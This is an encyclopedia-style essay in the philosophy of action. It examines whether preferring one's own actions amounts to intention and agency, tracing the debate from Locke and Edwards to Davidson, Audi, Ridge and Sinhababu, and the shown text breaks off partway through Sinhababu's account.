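# Whether preferring one's own actions is enough for agency: the preference analysis of intention

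## The claim that preferring an action is what makes it intended

The preference analysis of intention is the view that to intend or will an action is to prefer doing it to the alternatives. On this view, a being that can consider its own possible actions and prefer one to another is thereby an agent. The view belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. It goes back at least to John Locke, who wrote that the "preferring of Action to its absence, is the willing of it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom*).

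A person's arm can go up because she raises it or because somebody tickles her while she is asleep. In 1953, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the arm's going up from her raising it. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume had long before given versions of a simple answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* summarises as the view that an action is a movement caused by a desire, a volition or an act of will.

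*Volition* is the older name for an act of will, the mental event that supposedly starts or directs a voluntary movement. An *intention* is the state of being set on doing something, now or later. An *action* is something an agent does, and an *intentional action* is, roughly, one she does on purpose. Whether she does it on purpose depends on how one describes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, someone intentionally turns on a light and, by doing so, unintentionally alerts a burglar. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who shaped the modern debate, took this to be one event under two descriptions. It counts as an action because it is intentional under at least one of them.

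Finally, *agency* is the capacity to act. People keep it while they are unconscious, as Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*. They also keep it while somebody else is moving their arm, though they are not the agents of that movement.

The most widely held modern theory of intentional action is causal. In Davidson's 1963 version, a desire and a belief together explain what someone does. Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. Larry may also want cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but Davidson argued that the pair that explains it is the one that caused it. Later versions put an intention in between: desire and belief cause the intention, and the intention causes the movement. Davidson came to accept that intentions are more than beliefs and desires, and most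 philosophers of action now agree. Every version requires the causing to happen in the right way, since a mental state can also produce the matching movement by accident.

The preference analysis shares the causal part of this account but takes the cause to be a preference, which ranks one thing above another, rather than a desire, which is for a single thing. On this analysis, when an agent ranks one of their own possible actions above another, that ranking is already the intention.

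### The conditions

For a being S and an action A, the analysis comes to this. S does A intentionally when:

1. S represents doing A and at least one alternative, if only the alternative of not doing A;
2. S takes both to be in its power;
3. S prefers doing A to every alternative it is considering;
4. S does A because of that preference.

Conditions 1 to 3 are enough for S to intend A. Adding condition 4 gives the intentional action.

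The preference has to be a preference to do something. Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, distinguishes preferring to do one thing rather than another from preferring *that* one thing be so rather than another, and both of these from preferring one object to another, such as Venice to Florence. A farmer who prefers that it rain does not thereby intend anything. The distinction is harder to draw when the preferred state of affairs involves the person herself. Mulligan doubts that preferring to smoke is just preferring that one smokes, because somebody who intends to smoke need not have herself in mind as the one who will be smoking, and the same seems true of somebody who prefers to smoke. The distinction matters here because a person can have a preference about herself, such as that she sleep well tonight rather than badly, without intending to do anything.

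The power condition concerns what S believes. Someone who wakes up paralysed, does not yet know it, and prefers raising her arm to leaving it on the blanket meets conditions 1 to 3. She intends to raise her arm, though it does not move. Once she learns of the paralysis, she may still prefer a world in which the arm rises, but she no longer believes she can raise it, so she no longer intends to.

Logicians write *A* ≻ *B* for "A is strictly preferred to B" and usually treat the relation as asymmetric by definition, so if *A* ≻ *B*, then it is false that *B* ≻ *A*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists asymmetry among the relation's basic properties. This gives the preference analysis an advantage over any account built on desires alone. A person can want to go to the party and at the same time want to stay at home, even for long stretches, but she cannot strictly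 prefer each to the other. If intending is preferring, she cannot intend both either, which matches the way an intention, unlike a desire, seems to settle on one option.

Condition 3 requires the agent to prefer the action to every alternative, because preferring it to some of them is not enough for intending it. Suppose a man ranks coffee above tea and tea above having nothing, and thinks all three are available. He prefers tea to having nothing, but he intends to have coffee. The agent does not need a complete ranking, though, since someone can prefer one of five options to each of the others without working out how the other four compare.

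### What follows from what

Three claims go under the name of the preference analysis, and people often run them together:

- *Identity:* an intention is a preference of this kind.
- *Necessity:* nothing is an agent unless it has the capacity for such preferences.
- *Sufficiency:* anything with that capacity is an agent.

The identity claim reduces intention to preference, an attitude that philosophers and economists already use for other purposes. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, calls it a large and open question whether intentions reduce to desires, preferences and beliefs, and thinks that such reductions have too many drawbacks. Lumer (2011), in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, is more sympathetic to the thought behind them. He argues that a full intention has a volitive function, which is to express what the agent wants to do, all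 things considered, and an executive function, which is to start, guide and sustain the action. He complains that recent philosophers have defined intention by its executive function alone. He imagines creatures bred to serve, who start carrying out any order as soon as they hear it, whatever their own concerns. Lumer denies that what produces and steers their behaviour is an intention, because it expresses nothing that they want. A defender of the identity claim can agree, since these creatures act on no preference among their options.

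Preferring an action could be what makes it intended without being necessary for agency. Charles (1989), in *Intention*, reports that, according to commonsense psychology, very young children and some animals have beliefs and desires and act intentionally, yet lack intentions. If so, some agents never intend anything, and an account of what intentions are would not apply to them.

Sufficiency can also hold without identity. Lumer describes a model, due to Alfred Mele, in which judging an action to be best normally causes a separate state, the intention. Someone who accepts this model distinguishes preferences from intentions, but may still hold that any being able to prefer its own actions is an agent, provided that its preferences reliably lead to intentions. So an argument against identity does not by itself refute sufficiency, and many of the arguments philosophers have made against reducing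 intention to other attitudes are arguments only against identity.

The necessity and sufficiency claims are about a capacity that makes someone an agent and, when exercised, makes an act intentional. A sleeping person is still an agent, even though she prefers nothing at the time, at least in the sense of weighing one act against another. If someone prefers to raise her arm and a neighbour grabs and lifts it at that moment, she has used part of the capacity without performing the act, because her preference is not why the arm went up.

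That last case shows that the phrase "able to prefer its own actions" is ambiguous. It could mean only that a being can rank its actions, or that it can also act on the ranking. A being that surveys its possible movements and ranks them, but never moves as a result, has the ability only in the first sense. Lumer says that intentions without an executive function would be "powerless desires" and would leave us passive spectators. The sufficiency claim is far more plausible if the capacity includes being moved by one's preferences, which condition 4 is meant to require. Defenders of the version that requires only ranking need to argue that preferring an action one takes to be in one's power already involves some tendency to do it.

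### Sufficient for which agency?

The word "agency" covers capacities that have little in common. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) called the most basic of these minimal agency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view, a minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them in accordance with some goal or norm. They count bacteria as minimal agents. A bacterium need not represent its goal, let alone compare two courses of action, so the necessity claim is false of minimal agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, complains more broadly that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler agents.

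*Reflective agency*, the capacity to assess one's own motives and act on the result, is at the other end. Harry Frankfurt held in 1971 that this capacity separates persons from other agents. In terms of preference, it would require second-order preferences, which are preferences about which of one's preferences to have or act on. The four conditions don't include these. A being could prefer walking to sitting, and walk, without ever asking whether it wants to be moved by such preferences.

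*Intentional agency*, the capacity to act intentionally, lies between the two, and it is the kind of agency the preference analysis is about. Ferrero distinguishes a weak reading of "intentional", on which it means purposive behaviour, perhaps with a mental representation of the goal, from a strong reading that includes planning, knowledge of what one is doing and why, and readiness to give reasons. The preference analysis is more demanding than the weak reading, because S has to represent alternatives as open to it, and less demanding than the strong one, because S does not have to plan beyond the present choice or justify itself to anyone.

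Two cases in O'Brien's *Intentional agency* (2019) show where that places the boundary. In the first, a hungry cat stalks a pigeon, sees a large dog approaching, and retreats to lie in the sun. O'Brien stipulates that the cat cannot recognise that more than one course is open to it; it stops hunting simply because it is afraid. In the second, a hungry child reaches for an apple, notices her friend's protest, thinks it would be wrong to take the apple, and after some thought decides to leave it. The child meets all four conditions, but the cat, as O'Brien describes it, fails the first because it never considers two options. O'Brien wants to count both as intentional agents and to treat those that can decide among options as a subclass. Anyone who holds the necessity claim has to exclude the cat or argue that real cats compare options more than this one does.

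O'Brien also proposes several conditions that any intentional agent must meet, and these can be used to test the sufficiency claim. The agent must be able to behave purposefully, guided by intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs). It must be able to get round obstacles, unlike an imagined bee that keeps flying at nectar behind a barrier, and to revise its information rationally. It needs desires or something like them, and some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it. It must also control what it does itself, rather than merely being where the causes of its behaviour interact. If O'Brien is right and the capacity to prefer one's own actions is sufficient for intentional agency, anything with that capacity must meet all these conditions. A being that represents two options and acts on its preference between them easily meets some of them,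 since it has intentional states guiding its behaviour and something that works like a desire. It is not obvious that such a being also has independence and control, so a defender of sufficiency has to show that it does or that intentional agency doesn't require them.

### Which sense of "preference"?

How much of this is credible depends on what preferring is. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four concepts of preference in ordinary talk. One is favouring, as when a hiring policy gives preference to a group, which can be set aside because it doesn't imply that anyone compares anything in their mind. The other three are a felt sense, enjoying one thing more than another; a judged sense, judging one thing better than another; and a behavioural sense, choosing one thing over another when one knows that both are available.

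Suppose a woman with a toothache is due at the dentist. She would be more pleased to stay at home, but she judges it better on the whole to go, and she goes. She preferred staying in the felt sense, but she preferred going in the senses based on her judgment and her action.

The felt sense therefore gives the wrong answer about what she intended, unless one also counts her pleasure at the thought of a mended tooth. It is attractive because it requires so little. Hausman's example of a creature with preferences in this sense is his dog, which enjoys ground beef more than dry food. But preferences of this kind may be too simple to constitute intentions. Mulligan observes that if Sam is very pleased by one prospect and slightly pleased by another, it does not follow that Sam has any impression that the first is better. He may lack the idea of better altogether. His "preference" is then a relation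 between two likings, with no additional comparative attitude. Mulligan sketches a richer alternative, on which preferring is a distinct episode, an impression that one thing is better than another. This impression need not be a judgement, and it may begin a lasting preference as an act of judging begins a belief. This alternative would suit the preference analysis well, because the episode could be the volition and the lasting preference could be the intention.

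The judged sense gives the right result in the dentist case. In this sense, to prefer an action is to rank it above the alternatives in light of everything the agent considers relevant. Hausman thinks such total rankings determine choices unless something goes wrong in the execution. If he is right, this sense of preference already includes a link to action. But a being without evaluative concepts would then have no preferences, so the necessity claim would exclude most animals and perhaps infants. Weakness of will, which is intentionally doing one thing while judging another available action better, also counts against the identity claim more directly in this sense than in any other.

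In the behavioural sense of preference, an agent's preferences and actions cannot mismatch, since whatever she chooses is what she preferred. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists define preference by choice in this way, which was the origin of what they call revealed preference. But the preference analysis needs preferences to explain actions, and Christoph Fehige, in the Encyclopedia of Social Theory's *Preferences* (2006), worries that such explanations would be empty, asking how my tendency to do something could explain my doing it. Condition 4 would amount to the claim that S does A because S is disposed to do A. The sufficiency claim would be easy to satisfy and would tell us little, because any system with stable patterns of selection would come close to qualifying. Even Hausman's choice ranking has a mental component, since the chooser must know that she faces a choice,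 and conditions 1 and 2 have no basis without that knowledge.

Economists may be able to leave the matter open. Erik Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues that economics needs no explicit definition of preference of the kind Hausman seeks. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) defends the judged sense against Angner and other critics. A philosopher who explains intention by preference cannot leave it open, because an unexplained notion of preference would leave intention unexplained too.

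## Locke and Edwards on whether willing is preferring

In every edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke says that to prefer an action to its absence is to will it, but he seems to have stopped believing this after the first edition, which came out in 1689. By the second, in 1694, he had thought of cases in which people prefer or desire something without willing it. Sixty years later Jonathan Edwards, a New England theologian, argued that these cases fail as counterexamples because Locke mistook what the people in them will. The dispute is about what someone has to prefer for the preference to be a volition.

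### Willing as being more pleased

Earlier philosophers had tied the will closely to desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, the Scholastics thought of the will as the power of rational appetite, and Thomas Hobbes, who influenced Locke deeply, thought of it as simply the power of desire. In Hobbes's account, a person who is deliberating has a series of appetites for an action and aversions to it. Her will is the appetite or aversion she has just before she acts or refrains, and it differs from the earlier ones only in coming last.

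In the first edition of the Essay, Locke defines the will as the power to prefer thinking about something to not thinking about it, or moving a part of the body to keeping it still. A volition is an exercise of that power, an actual preferring. Locke means preferring in the felt sense, as "the being pleased more with the one, than the other". So if a woman is more pleased with her arm's going up than with its staying at her side, she wills it to go up.

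Some readers have tried to interpret the first edition's account as less passive. In the seventeenth century "prefer" could also mean "promote", as in the saying that a little shaking prefers the growth of a tree. Matthew Stuart suggests that this older meaning may explain why Locke also calls willing "choosing", which sounds more like an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on Locke reject this suggestion because Locke writes of preferring one thing *to* another, a phrase that never meant promoting one thing over another. Locke's first account does seem to make a volition a state of being pleased.

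In the first edition of the *Essay*, Locke defined volition, "regarding only what is in our power", as preferring the doing of any thing to the not doing of it (quoted in Walsh 2010, *'Things' for 'Actions'*). He later restricted the objects of volition to actions. In July 1693 he wrote to his friend William Molyneux that he had "put things for actions", and that correcting the slip had given him a new view of human freedom.

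Commentators have struggled to see why one word mattered so much. Paul Ramsey thought that Locke had begun to distinguish the objects people choose from their acts of choosing, and had concluded that the will is concerned with acts to be done. Walsh doubts that Locke ever drew that distinction and offers a simpler explanation. If people must have a volition about any "thing" in their power that comes to mind, and a volition is itself such a thing, then they need a volition about whether to have that volition, and so on without end. The word "action" blocks the regress because, on her reading, Locke thought of volitions as states we have rather than actions we do. On either explanation, Locke was narrowing the object of volition to the agent's own actions, and Edwards later narrowed it further.

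### Willing as commanding

In the second edition, Locke describes a volition as an act in which the mind directs its thought to producing an action and so exerts its power to produce it. He compares this to giving an order. The mind can only order an action that it takes to be in its power, so volition now requires the agent to believe that she has that power.

Glauser (2003), in *Thinking and Willing in Locke's Theory of Human Freedom*, finds that a volition depends on thought, because nobody can order herself to do something without an idea of what she is ordering. A volition also comes with an effort to perform the action. The volition presumably lasts as long as the action does, so someone tying her shoelaces keeps willing to tie them until they are tied. A desire need not involve any effort, since people can want things for years without trying to get them.

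Locke was not very sure of his new account. He called volition a very simple act, which readers would understand better by noticing what they do when they will something than by any description. He also kept much of his old language. In the same section as his first counterexample to the preference account, he comes very close to the sufficiency claim when he asks whether anyone can deny that an agent able "to think on its own actions, and to prefer their doing or omission" has a will.

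Locke adds that the will is nothing but such a power, which is hard to reconcile with his counterexample unless he is using "prefer" loosely to mean "command". But he could have dropped that addition and kept the rest. Perhaps volitions are commands that follow from preferences, and any being that can prefer some of its own actions to others can also give itself those commands. In that case, Locke's counterexamples would refute the claim that willing is preferring, but not the claim that being able to prefer one's own actions is enough for agency.

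### Locke's three counterexamples

The first counterexample is a man who would prefer flying to walking. Nobody would say that he wills to fly. The idea of flying may please him more than the idea of doing anything else, but he can't order himself to fly because he doesn't believe he can.

Next, Locke imagines that a man he cannot refuse obliges him to try to persuade someone of something. While Locke speaks, he hopes that he will fail. He wills an action that tends one way, while his desire tends the opposite way.

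The last case depends on the medicine of the time. A violent attack of gout in a man's hands or feet cures his drowsiness or brings back his appetite. He wants the pain to stop, but he fears that ending it would send the harmful humour to a more vital part of his body, so he never wills any action that might remove it.

Only the flying case is explicitly about preference. The other two are about desire, and they count against the preference account only if preferring something is desiring it more. In the first edition Locke had said that it is, so he had good reason to think that these two cases refuted him. Someone who understands preference differently has less reason to worry about them.

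### Edwards's reply

Edwards answers Locke in *Concerning the Nature of the Will*, the opening section of his *Freedom of the Will* (1754). He defines the will as that by which the mind chooses anything. He holds that choosing always means choosing one thing rather than another, and that even someone who refuses an offer chooses its absence.

Edwards replies to Locke by distinguishing between the immediate and remote objects of a preference. When a man walks across a room, being on the other side is the remote object. The immediate object is a certain exertion of his legs and feet now. Edwards thinks that willing this exertion is just preferring to make it rather than not make it. So to show that willing and preferring can conflict, Locke would need an example of someone who wills one thing and prefers the contrary with respect to the same object. Edwards argues that none of Locke's examples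 meets this condition.

The man who would like to fly prefers flying only as a remote object. He doesn't prefer to move his arms or legs in any way in order to fly, because he expects that no movement would work. So he has no immediate preference, and therefore no volition. Edwards's account also gives the right result if the man's beliefs change. If he becomes convinced that he could take off by flapping his arms, and so prefers flapping them to keeping them still, then he wills to flap them and will probably do it.

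In the persuasion case, Edwards distinguishes uttering the words from their succeeding. The speaker wills and, all things considered, wants to utter them, but he neither wills nor wants them to succeed. If this were a conflict between will and desire, Edwards says, we would also have to say that desire conflicts with desire whenever somebody wants to make a speech and wants it to have no effect. This seems right to me only about the speaker's ranking. Edwards also says that the speaker has no desire *not* to utter the words, which is hard to believe of someone acting under pressure, who may hate every word. The preference analysis doesn't need this stronger claim, because someone can desire both to speak and not to speak but can't strictly prefer each to the other.

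Edwards remarks only that the same could be said of the gout case. The man desires relief but refuses the treatment. The relief and the treatment are, however, harder to separate than the words and their success, since he expects the treatment to bring the relief he wants. He believes that the treatment would end the pain but risk something worse, and that leaving the gout alone would be safer but would not end the pain. Other things being equal, he would rather be without the pain, but because of the risk he prefers leaving the gout alone to taking the treatment. So he desires to take the treatment but does not prefer to take it, and therefore does not will to take it.

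Edwards's reply therefore works for both cases about desire, provided that the preference reflects everything the agent thinks relevant. It works less well if preferring something means feeling more pleased by it. The reluctant speaker might feel much more pleased by the thought of keeping quiet, yet he speaks. Edwards moves between "liking better" and choosing "all things considered" as if they were the same, but his reply to Locke depends on the second.

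### Believing that one can do it

The flying case raises a further difficulty. Edwards reports that all he notices in himself while walking is that he prefers certain movements from moment to moment, "together with a concurring habitual expectation" that they will follow. The would-be flyer lacks, first of all, this expectation, so it is unclear whether willing is just preferring or preferring *and* expecting to succeed.

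Edwards seems to think that the preference disappears along with the expectation, because nobody prefers an exertion that he thinks is wholly in vain. This is plausible when the exertion is only a means, but less so when someone prefers a bodily movement for itself. A boy who can't wiggle his ears may prefer that they wiggle now. The wiggling is an immediate object, the sort of bodily change that Edwards says we will. But the boy, who knows he can't do it, doesn't will it.

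Edwards could reply that the boy prefers the wiggling but not the exertion. If the exertion is a contraction of the muscles round the ears, the boy can prefer that too. If it is trying to move the ears, then a volition is a preference for trying, and trying to move is very much like what Locke meant by a volition. The preference analysis would then explain willing as a preference for something that already involves willing.

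It is better to treat the belief as a further condition. In the earlier case of someone who wakes up paralysed, learning of the paralysis ends her volition to raise her arm, though she may still rank raising it above leaving it where it is. Let *C* be the set of actions that an agent believes are open to her. She wills *A* only if *A* is in *C* and *A* ≻ *B* for every other action *B* in *C* that she is considering. If her beliefs change *C*, what she wills can change while her ranking stays the same. The belief doesn't favour any action, but it determines which actions she can will, and her preferences cannot determine that, however strong they are.

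Edwards describes an agent who expects to succeed because she always has in the past. That is too strong as a general condition on willing. A woman recovering from a stroke can try to move a finger with no idea whether it will move, and she surely wills something. And if willing required an expectation learned from earlier movements that followed preferences, nobody could ever have willed a first movement. We can avoid both problems by requiring only that the agent not believe the action is out of her power. Locke's own reason for the restriction, that nobody acts for an end she judges unattainable, supports only this weaker condition.

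An agent's belief about what is in his power can be false. Locke says that a paralysed man sits still voluntarily as long as he prefers sitting still to moving. Stuart objects that it is as odd to will not to do something one thinks impossible as to will to do it. For example, one can't will to refrain from jumping over one's house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes reply that Locke never implies that the man knows he is paralysed. If he doesn't know, moving and sitting still both seem open to him, and he can will to sit still. If he does know, Stuart's objection stands. So the power condition has to cover the alternatives as well as the action the agent prefers.

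### What a command might add

Edwards thought everyone would agree that every volition involves a preference, some leaning of the mind towards one side, but he did not insist that willing and preferring are the same thing. He concluded that a mind in perfect equilibrium wills nothing. That conclusion would hold even if volitions were commands, as long as nobody gives herself a command without having a preference. But people seem to do this when they pick one of two identical things.

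Locke and Edwards differ more over how the preference moves the body. Edwards says that God has made human beings so that, when the soul prefers an immediate exertion, the movement follows instantly. On this view, the connection between preference and movement is a fact about how we are made, not part of preferring itself. A soul without such a body could have the same preferences and never move anything. Locke's command, by contrast, already includes the exertion of a power, which is the main attraction of his second edition for anyone who thinks a volition must have an executive function.

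Gottfried Leibniz took an intermediate view. In his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to Locke completed by 1704, he defined volition as a tendency towards what one finds good and away from what one finds bad. This tendency arises directly from one's awareness of those things as good or bad. The definition includes a tendency to act but no inner command. Defenders of the preference analysis who want preferring to include some tendency to act could adopt it, adding that the tendency must be towards one action rather than another. They would then have to give up the idea, from the first edition of Locke's *Essay*, that preferring is only being pleased.

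### Suspending a desire

In the second edition, Locke also changed his view of what determines the will. He had said it was the greater good, real or apparent. Molyneux complained that this makes all sins come from our understandings, and that it seems harsh to damn a man for understanding no better than he does. Locke now said that we are moved by *uneasiness*, his word for bodily pain and any disquiet of the mind. A drunkard can see that he is losing his health and money, but he misses his drink and his companions, so he goes to the tavern.

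Locke held that the will ordinarily follows the most pressing uneasiness that a person thinks he can remove. But he also held that we can usually suspend a desire, holding off from acting on it while we examine whether its object is really good. Walsh, in *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*, reconstructs the process. A man isn't sure that some present pleasure is a true good, so he suspends his desire for it. He examines the pleasure and concludes that he ought to give it up for something more distant. His uneasiness about it then diminishes, and another uneasiness determines his will.

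While the man examines his strongest desire, he still has it but does not will to act on it. If preferring is having a stronger desire, then he prefers something without willing it. He also believes that it is in his power, so the power condition does not rule out the case. A defender of Edwards can again appeal to the immediate object of the preference. The man would like the drink, but at this moment he prefers thinking about it to reaching for the glass.

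This treats suspending a desire as something the man prefers and does, and it is unclear whether Locke can allow that. Walsh points out that if suspending is an act of will, some uneasiness has to motivate it, and it is hard to see how the man could become uneasy enough to suspend his desire without having already suspended it. She argues that the power to suspend is passive, partly because Locke calls it the "source" and "hinge" of liberty, words she thinks he elsewhere reserves for passive powers. In her earlier paper she called suspending a desire something we do, and most commentators still take the power to be active.

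If Walsh's later view is right, the man does not will the pause, so it need not come from a preference. The defender must then say that the man does not yet prefer the drink in the relevant sense. This is natural if preferring means judging something better, because he hasn't finished judging. It also fits Glauser's account of Locke, on which a "last judgement" that something is better here and now precedes and determines every volition, whether the person has thought hard or acted on impulse. But the judged preference then causes the volition, and Locke would still deny that they are the same thing.

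The ability to suspend a desire may matter more for freedom than for willing. In *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, Leisinger discusses a kleptomaniac who cannot suspend her compulsion to steal a necklace but would leave it if she willed to. On the usual interpretation of Locke, she is free because what she does depends on what she wills. Leisinger argues that Locke would call her unfree because her own judgement doesn't determine her volition. Either way, she wills to take the necklace. If she also compares taking it with leaving it and takes it because she prefers to, the preference analysis counts her as acting intentionally, without having to count her as free.

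Leibniz also objected to Locke's claim that once somebody thinks of an action in her power, she must will either to do it or not to do it. Locke reasoned that the action will either happen or not, and that either outcome will result from her will. Leibniz replied that the action can fail to happen because she has put off deciding. His example was the judges of the Areopagus in Athens, who found one case so difficult that they adjourned it for a hundred years.

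In the last edition, Locke restricted his claim to actions proposed "as presently to be done". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may need to restrict it further, to processes already under way. A man who is walking when someone suggests that he stop must will either to go on or to stop. But a father whose children ask him to get up and make dinner can put off deciding, and so stay in his chair without having willed to stay there.

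Edwards can say that the father has not yet compared getting up with staying in the chair, or that he has and prefers to stay a few more minutes. But neither answer works for some postponed decisions about the future. Suppose a woman is considering a job that starts next spring. She has compared it with her other options, ranks it first and believes that she could do it, but she wants to sleep on it before deciding. She prefers taking the job but does not yet intend to take it, and the absence of some bodily exertion now cannot explain why.

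## How a preference among actions could amount to an intention

The woman who wants to sleep on the job offer is a problem for modern theories too. Davidson's 1963 theory did not cover someone who intends to do something next month but has not begun. By 1978 he called this pure intending, and he thought something like it occurs in any action that takes time. A person writing the word "action" already intends to write the "c" while she is writing the "a". An account of intention therefore has to cover what people intend to do later as well as what they are doing now. Several philosophers have tried to build one from desires, beliefs and comparisons, but they disagree about what must be added to a preference to make it an intention.

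Take a traveller who has to be at a meeting in another city on Tuesday morning. She can take the train or drive. She thinks the train will be on time with a probability of 0.8, and going by train is worth 10 to her if it is on time and 2 if it is late. The car will get her there on time with a probability of 0.9, but she dislikes driving, so going by car is worth 9 on time and 1 late. The expected values are:

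- train: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4
- car: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

If she prefers whichever option has the higher expected value, she slightly prefers the train. Whether she intends to take it is a further question.

### Belief plus desire

Robert Audi gave one of the clearest formulas in 1973, and Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, quotes it in full. Slightly simplified, a person intends to do *A* if and only if:

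1. she believes that she will, or probably will, do *A*;
2. she wants to do *A*, and has not temporarily forgotten that she does;
3. she has no incompatible want, or set of incompatible wants, that is at least as strong, unless she has lost sight of the want or of the conflict.

Let *w*(*A*) be the strength of her want to do *A*. Leaving aside what she has lost sight of, the third condition requires *w*(*A*) > *w*(*B*) for every *B* that rules *A* out. This is close to the preference analysis with a belief added.

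Audi's phrase about sets of wants needs a restriction, though. Suppose the traveller could also go by coach, and that her wants are as strong as the expected values, which are 8.4 for the train, 8.2 for driving and 2 for the coach. Her wants to drive and to take the coach add up to 10.2, which is more than 8.4. Taken literally, the condition then implies that she can't intend to take the train, even though she wants it more than either alternative and can't do both of the others. Audi presumably means sets of wants that she could satisfy together. The preference analysis avoids this problem because it compares the train with each alternative separately.

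Wayne Davis (1984) thought that someone could desire something and believe it will happen without intending it. In his example, somebody pushes John out of a helicopter over a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he hits the water, and he wants to scare them because his arch-enemy is fishing there, but he doesn't intend to. Audi had accepted a similar result about a man who wants to insult someone and foresees that his own involuntary grimace will do it. Davis instead required the belief to rest on the desire. On his formula, *S* intends that *p* if and only if *S* believes that *p* because *S* desires that *p* and believes that this desire will motivate actions that make *p* true. John doesn't intend to scare the fish because his belief that he will scare them rests on the fact that he is falling, not on his desire.

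Davis offered this connection as a replacement for Audi's third condition, so his formula contains no comparison of desires. A stronger wish to drive would matter only because the traveller, knowing about it, would no longer expect to act on her wish to take the train. If she misjudged her desires and expected to act on the weaker one, then on Davis's formula, but not on Audi's, she could intend to take the train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* raises a different objection, that the belief in Davis's account only registers what is going to happen, while the desire provides all the motivation.

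Both accounts require the agent to believe that she will act, which is more than the preference analysis requires. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies but doubts that he is succeeding. If he is succeeding, he is making them intentionally. Audi later defended the belief condition in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* by appeal to planning. In his example, he can plan to reach New York by nightfall because he intends to take an afternoon train and believes that he will take it. If he thought he would probably miss the train, he would only hope to catch it and would not plan on getting there.

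This is a good description of planning, but people may have intentions they are too unsure of to build plans on. Audi also allows that someone can act intentionally for an end she merely hopes to achieve. On this view, the man with the carbon paper would make ten copies intentionally without intending to make ten. The preference analysis uses the same preference to explain both acting intentionally and intending, so it cannot separate them as easily.

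Audi was discussing a book by the legal theorist Michael Moore, who thought that a comparison of strengths could never be enough for an intention. Moore held that there is always some conflict between desires, and that it is not resolved by one desire being the strongest. The traveller may want to take the train with a strength of 8.4 and the car with a strength of 8.2, and still be torn between them.

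### Davidson's unconditional judgement

Davidson's own 1978 account includes a judgement that could resolve the conflict. He thought that wanting something sweet corresponds to holding that an action is desirable *in so far as* it is eating something sweet. The same action may also be eating something poisonous, and so be undesirable in that respect. A person who acts goes beyond these partial judgements and holds that the action is desirable without qualification. For Davidson, this all-out judgement is the intention. On this account, *S* intends to do *A* if and only if *S* judges outright that doing *A* is desirable, given what *S* believes about the future. Someone who believes that *A* is impossible cannot make this judgement, and so cannot intend to do *A*.

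Davidson's examples suggest a comparison, although "desirable" is not a comparative word. In one, he wants to go to London next week but does not intend to, because going would interfere with things he wants more. Speaks's *Davidson on pure intending* (2009) therefore takes the judgement to be that the action is the best of those the agent can perform. On that reading, Davidson's intention is a preference in the judged sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention* also considers a weaker reading, on which the action need only be no worse than the others, and reports Bratman's objection that both readings fail when two options are equally good.

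Tolvanen quotes two openly comparative principles from Davidson's work in 1970. If an agent wants to do *x* more than *y* and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *x* if she does either of them intentionally. And if she judges *x* better than *y*, she wants to do *x* more. The first principle connects preferring with acting, but only on the condition that she does one of the two intentionally. A traveller who prefers to take the train but is still sitting at her kitchen table does not violate it, and it does not imply that she intends anything yet.

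It is doubtful whether the 1978 account reduces intention to anything else. Hossein Khani (2021), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads it as anti-reductionist and treats intention as an irreducible state of the person. Davidson says no weight should rest on the word "judgement", because he is describing the form of sentences that would express various attitudes. If so, calling an intention an all-out judgement groups it with wants and other favourable attitudes but does not explain how to recognise an intention independently. The comparative reading would be more informative, since people can compare taking a train with taking a car before they intend to do either.

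### Two Humean accounts

Later attempts at a reduction have gone back to desire. They are called Humean after David Hume, who held that reason alone moves nobody to act. Michael Ridge's "Humean Intentions" (1998), as Tolvanen sets it out, has four conditions. *A* intends to do *X* if and only if:

1. *A* desires to do *X*;
2. *A* does not believe that doing *X* is beyond her control;
3. there is no *Y* that she desires as much or more, does not believe to be beyond her control, and thinks she would have to give up in order to do *X*;
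4. *A* desires not to deliberate any more about whether to do *X* unless new, relevant information comes to light.

The second condition is as weak as the one that fits the woman recovering from a stroke. The third is the comparison. The fourth, which is new, requires that the person not want to go on deliberating. The woman who wants to sleep on the job offer meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, so she does not yet intend to take the job.

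Tolvanen finds two gaps in the fourth condition. First, Ridge doesn't require the desire to stop deliberating to be stronger than a rival desire to continue. Second, he says that someone desires something if she is disposed either to take the steps she thinks necessary for it or to feel pleasure when she comes to believe it is so. The woman could therefore satisfy the condition by being disposed to feel relieved if she found that she had stopped thinking about the job, even while she went on thinking about it all night. Ridge could close both gaps by requiring her to prefer leaving the question alone to reopening it, in a sense of "prefer" that affects what she does.

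Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, has no such condition. On his account, a person intends that *p* if, for some behaviour *B* and situation *S*:

1. she desires that *p*;
2. she believes that *S* will come about, and that doing *B* in *S* would make *p* more likely;
3. if she came to believe that *S* had come about, the desire and the belief would, without further practical reasoning, produce enough motivational force to make her start doing *B*.

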